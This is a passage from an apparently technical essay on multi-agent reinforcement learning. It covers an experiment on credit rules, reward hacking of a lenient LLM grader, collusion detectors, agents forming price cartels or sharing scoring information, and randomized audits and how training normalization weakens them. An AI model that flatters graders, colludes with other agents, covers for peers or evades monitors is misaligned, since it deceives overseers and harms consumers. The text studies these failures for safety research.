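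That score was the only reward. The grader never saw the tests for the program. Separate software ran the tests, and Park recorded the results without using them in training. The main measure was the over-reward gap, the grader's average score minus the share of programs that passed.

Park compared three credit rules:

- With a shared reward, every agent received the grader's score.
- With counterfactual credit, each agent received the grader's score minus the score after the software had regenerated that agent's messages and kept the others' messages fixed.
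- With per-agent grades, the grader scored each agent's contribution directly.

Park also trained a single agent. Training used GRPO, with problems drawn from a set of 200 and four attempts at each. Park trained each version five times, for 240 steps per run, with different random seeds. The table gives results on 50 other problems, with standard errors.

| Version | Programs that passed | Grader's score | Over-reward gap |
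|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, shared reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Team, per-agent grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

Between the halfway point and the end of training, the gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.03 with counterfactual credit and from 0.31 to 0.25 with per-agent grades. No version passed more held-out tests at the end than halfway through.

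Counterfactual credit and the shared reward differ in gap by about 2.6 standard errors, so that difference is probably real. Their pass rates differ by only about 1.5 standard errors, which could be chance. Park had expected per-agent grades to widen the gap, but they did no worse than the shared reward. The single agent's results varied too much between runs to show whether teams exploit a grader more than it does.

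The grader gave high scores to programs that failed, averaging 0.61, compared with 0.73 for those that passed. It gave one failed program 0.8 and praised the team for improving its code "through discussion and peer review". By contrast, it scored a correct program below 0.5 on only 1.3 per cent of tasks.

This generosity also makes the over-reward gap an imperfect measure of exploitation, because the gap shrinks as a team solves more problems. If failed programs always averaged 0.61 and correct ones 0.73, the gap would be 0.17 for a team that passed half the problems and 0.08 for one that passed 60 per cent. Some of counterfactual credit's advantage on this measure therefore comes from solving more problems rather than from exploiting the grader less.

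### Did the agents collude?

Park tested for free-riding by replacing one trained agent with the untrained model. This changed the grader's score by at most 0.03 across the three kinds of team, and Park concluded there was little free-riding. But the test compares a trained agent with an untrained one, not with an absent one, so a small change could also mean that training had taught each agent little that affected the score.

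A second test checked whether agents held back in teams by comparing what an agent contributed alone and in its team. The teams scored between 0.26 and 0.43, which Park did not consider a clear sign of holding back. The single agent, which had no team, scored 0.33, so the measure seems to pick up something other than holding back.

To test for collusion, Park trained a simple text classifier to predict from a transcript whether the attempt was in the half with the larger over-reward gaps. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 69 per cent of the time with the shared reward, 67 per cent with per-agent grades and 73 per cent with counterfactual credit. It was right 74 per cent of the time with the single agent, which had nobody to collude with, so it was picking up wording that goes with generous scores rather than agreement between agents.

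Tools built to detect collusion can make a similar mistake. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, examined detectors that read a model's internal activity. Researchers had trained and tested these detectors on agents that colluded when instructed to and honest agents that had no such instructions. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions as the colluders but refused. One published detector, which had looked almost perfect, could not tell these agents from the colluders. For Park's classifier, a fair comparison would need agents that flattered the grader independently of one another.

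Park also compared agents that thought the chat was private with agents that knew about the monitor. A difference that looked clear after 120 steps did not hold up after 240 steps and more runs. The experiment therefore shows agents exploiting a weak grader but gives no evidence that they colluded to do so. It also covers only one pair of models and one kind of task.

### Why did counterfactual credit help?

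Park's explanation is that counterfactual credit ties an agent's reward to its real effect, which is harder to fake than a grade. But that effect is measured by the same score, so the credit inherits the score's flaws. If a confident paragraph adds 0.3 to the score without improving the program, the agent that writes it gains 0.3 under either shared or counterfactual reward. A proper difference reward has the same average gradient as the shared reward, so agents should learn the same flattery from it, perhaps sooner because it is less noisy.

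The results don't fit that prediction. The teams with counterfactual credit got the lowest grader scores of the three kinds of team. Their grader score on the held-out problems fell from about 0.70 to 0.63 in the second half of training, while their pass rate held steady. Something kept the training from optimizing strongly for the grader's score.

The way the credit enters the update is a likely cause. Normally the software calculates each agent's reward and then turns it into an advantage. In Park's description, the software calculates one advantage for the whole team from the grader's score and then multiplies it by each agent's credit. Under the shared reward, the multiplier is the score itself, which is never negative and averaged about 0.75 in these teams. Under counterfactual credit, the multiplier is the difference between two scores, which can be close to zero or negative. For example,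 if an agent's messages raise or lower the score by 0.2, its multiplier is 0.2 or -0.2.

| Team's attempt | Agent's effect on the score | Advantage | Multiplier | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Raised it | +1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Above average | Lowered it | +1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Below average | Raised it | −1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Below average | Lowered it | −1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

When the attempt is below average, the update has the wrong sign, so it discourages an agent that helped and encourages one that did harm. Over many attempts, much of the pressure to please the grader could cancel out, leaving less than under the shared reward. Many training programs scale up small updates, but that can't restore the pressure that has cancelled.

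This account is incomplete, because weak updates alone would not explain how much the teams with counterfactual credit learned. Their pass rate on the training problems rose by 0.13, almost as much as the 0.15 under the shared reward.

Park's rule also holds later messages fixed when it regenerates an agent's message, so an agent whose suggestion leads a teammate to fix a bug gets credit only for how the suggestion itself looks to the grader. That should encourage flattery, so holding later messages fixed doesn't explain the result either.

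Park did not report how the untrained team performed. If it already passed about 60 per cent of the held-out problems, training on the shared reward or the per-agent grades made the models worse, while training on counterfactual credit did little harm. A useful control would be to stop training on the shared reward when the grader's score reaches 0.63 and compare pass rates at that point. Another would be to subtract the counterfactual score before calculating the advantage, as a difference reward requires. Until someone runs these controls, Park's result is weak evidence that difference rewards protect a flawed grader.

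### Separate rewards don't prevent collusion

If a shared score gives agents a reason to cover for one another, rewarding each agent separately might seem safer. Anthropic tested separate rewards in a pricing game where three to eight sellers paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. In this game, known as Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition pushes the price down towards cost.

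The agents began to collude almost immediately when they had a private channel, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

Selfish sellers can do this because they meet repeatedly. Suppose three sellers charge 20 for something that costs them 10, and share 30 customers equally. Each earns 100 a round. A seller that charges slightly less takes nearly 300 in one round, but if its rivals then cut their prices to cost, it earns nothing afterwards. With $n$ sellers and a probability $\delta$ that another round follows, keeping the price high is worthwhile if

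$$\frac{1}{1-\delta}\ge n$$

The left side is the number of rounds the seller can expect, including the current one. Three sellers need to expect at least three rounds, and eight sellers at least eight. They don't have to care about each other's profits.

Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Competition also leads sellers to charge the same price, equal to their cost, and copies of one model may pick the same number independently. Anthropic did not publish the price levels or the number of runs. However, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also found that sellers without an explicit communication channel can drift into strategies that keep prices high. Warnings against collusion were often not enough when collusion was still profitable and nothing in the environment prevented it. In another simulation, agents competed for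 cheap computing time, and two of them could end up moving each other's jobs forward while the rest waited.

The same logic applies to a pipeline where two coders review each other's modules and each receives only its own module's score. Reporting a bug earns the reviewer nothing and may bring a harsh review in return, so both do better by approving. Assigning reviewers anonymously and at random makes favours harder to return, but the designer still has to give reviewers a reason to report bugs.

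Both sets of pricing results come from already trained models whose instructions described the payoffs. Anderson describes how Claude formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and on resisting exploitation by other agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out for Opus 4.8. The case shows that training can encourage collusion among competitors, but not which reward was responsible.

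Agents in separate evaluations can also cooperate. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had communicated and shared information about how they were scored. In *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement*, Khoriaty and Riché (2026) present what they acknowledge is a speculative argument that agents trained together could influence each other's learning by choosing which agents to help.

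### Checking the checker

Adding another model to watch for collusion does not reliably stop it. Anderson argues that as long as collusion earns a high reward, training pushes agents to collude more subtly or to hide it from the new grader too. Reading the agents' public conversation may not reveal much. In Mohsin and Rahman's simulated committees, the colluders had a private channel, and in 57 per cent of attempts none of them argued publicly for their chosen option before the vote. A detector that read the agents' internal activity, trained on agents that had freely chosen whether to join the collusion, caught 45 per cent of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

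A designer can also test some of the work directly. In the first payoff table, the checker gains 0.6 by approving a flawed program. If the software runs the real tests on a random tenth of programs and penalises the checker for any flawed one it approved, the penalty must exceed 0.6/0.1, or 6, to deter it. A developer can put a penalty of any size into an agent's reward, whereas employers can't fine people without limit. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) concludes that rare audits can therefore deter every type of agent, if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and agents can't learn in advance when an audit will happen.

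GRPO undermines this approach because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose a checker reviews the same flawed program four times, approving it twice and reporting the error twice. Without an audit, each approval gets an advantage of +1 and each report gets −1. If the software audits one of the approvals, its advantage can't fall below −1.73, however large the penalty, and the other approval still gets a positive advantage. In this example, training favours approval on average unless the software audits more than about 37 per cent of reviews.

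MAGRPO subtracts the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation, which preserves the size of the penalty. With this method, a penalty above 6 would on average discourage approving the flawed program, even if the software audited only one review in ten. The updates would be noisy, because in 81 per cent of groups like this one the software would audit neither approval, and the update would still favour approving the program.

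Gans and Holden also find that under stronger auditing, the violations that still occur are better hidden. If agents can erase the evidence, the designer has to make concealment harder or misconduct less rewarding, for example by giving agents credit for stopping. In the payoff table, an extra 0.6 for a confirmed error report would remove the checker's gain from approving a flawed program. Only the checker should receive this credit, because a coder that also received it would earn as much when the checker reported an error as when it approved the flawed program.
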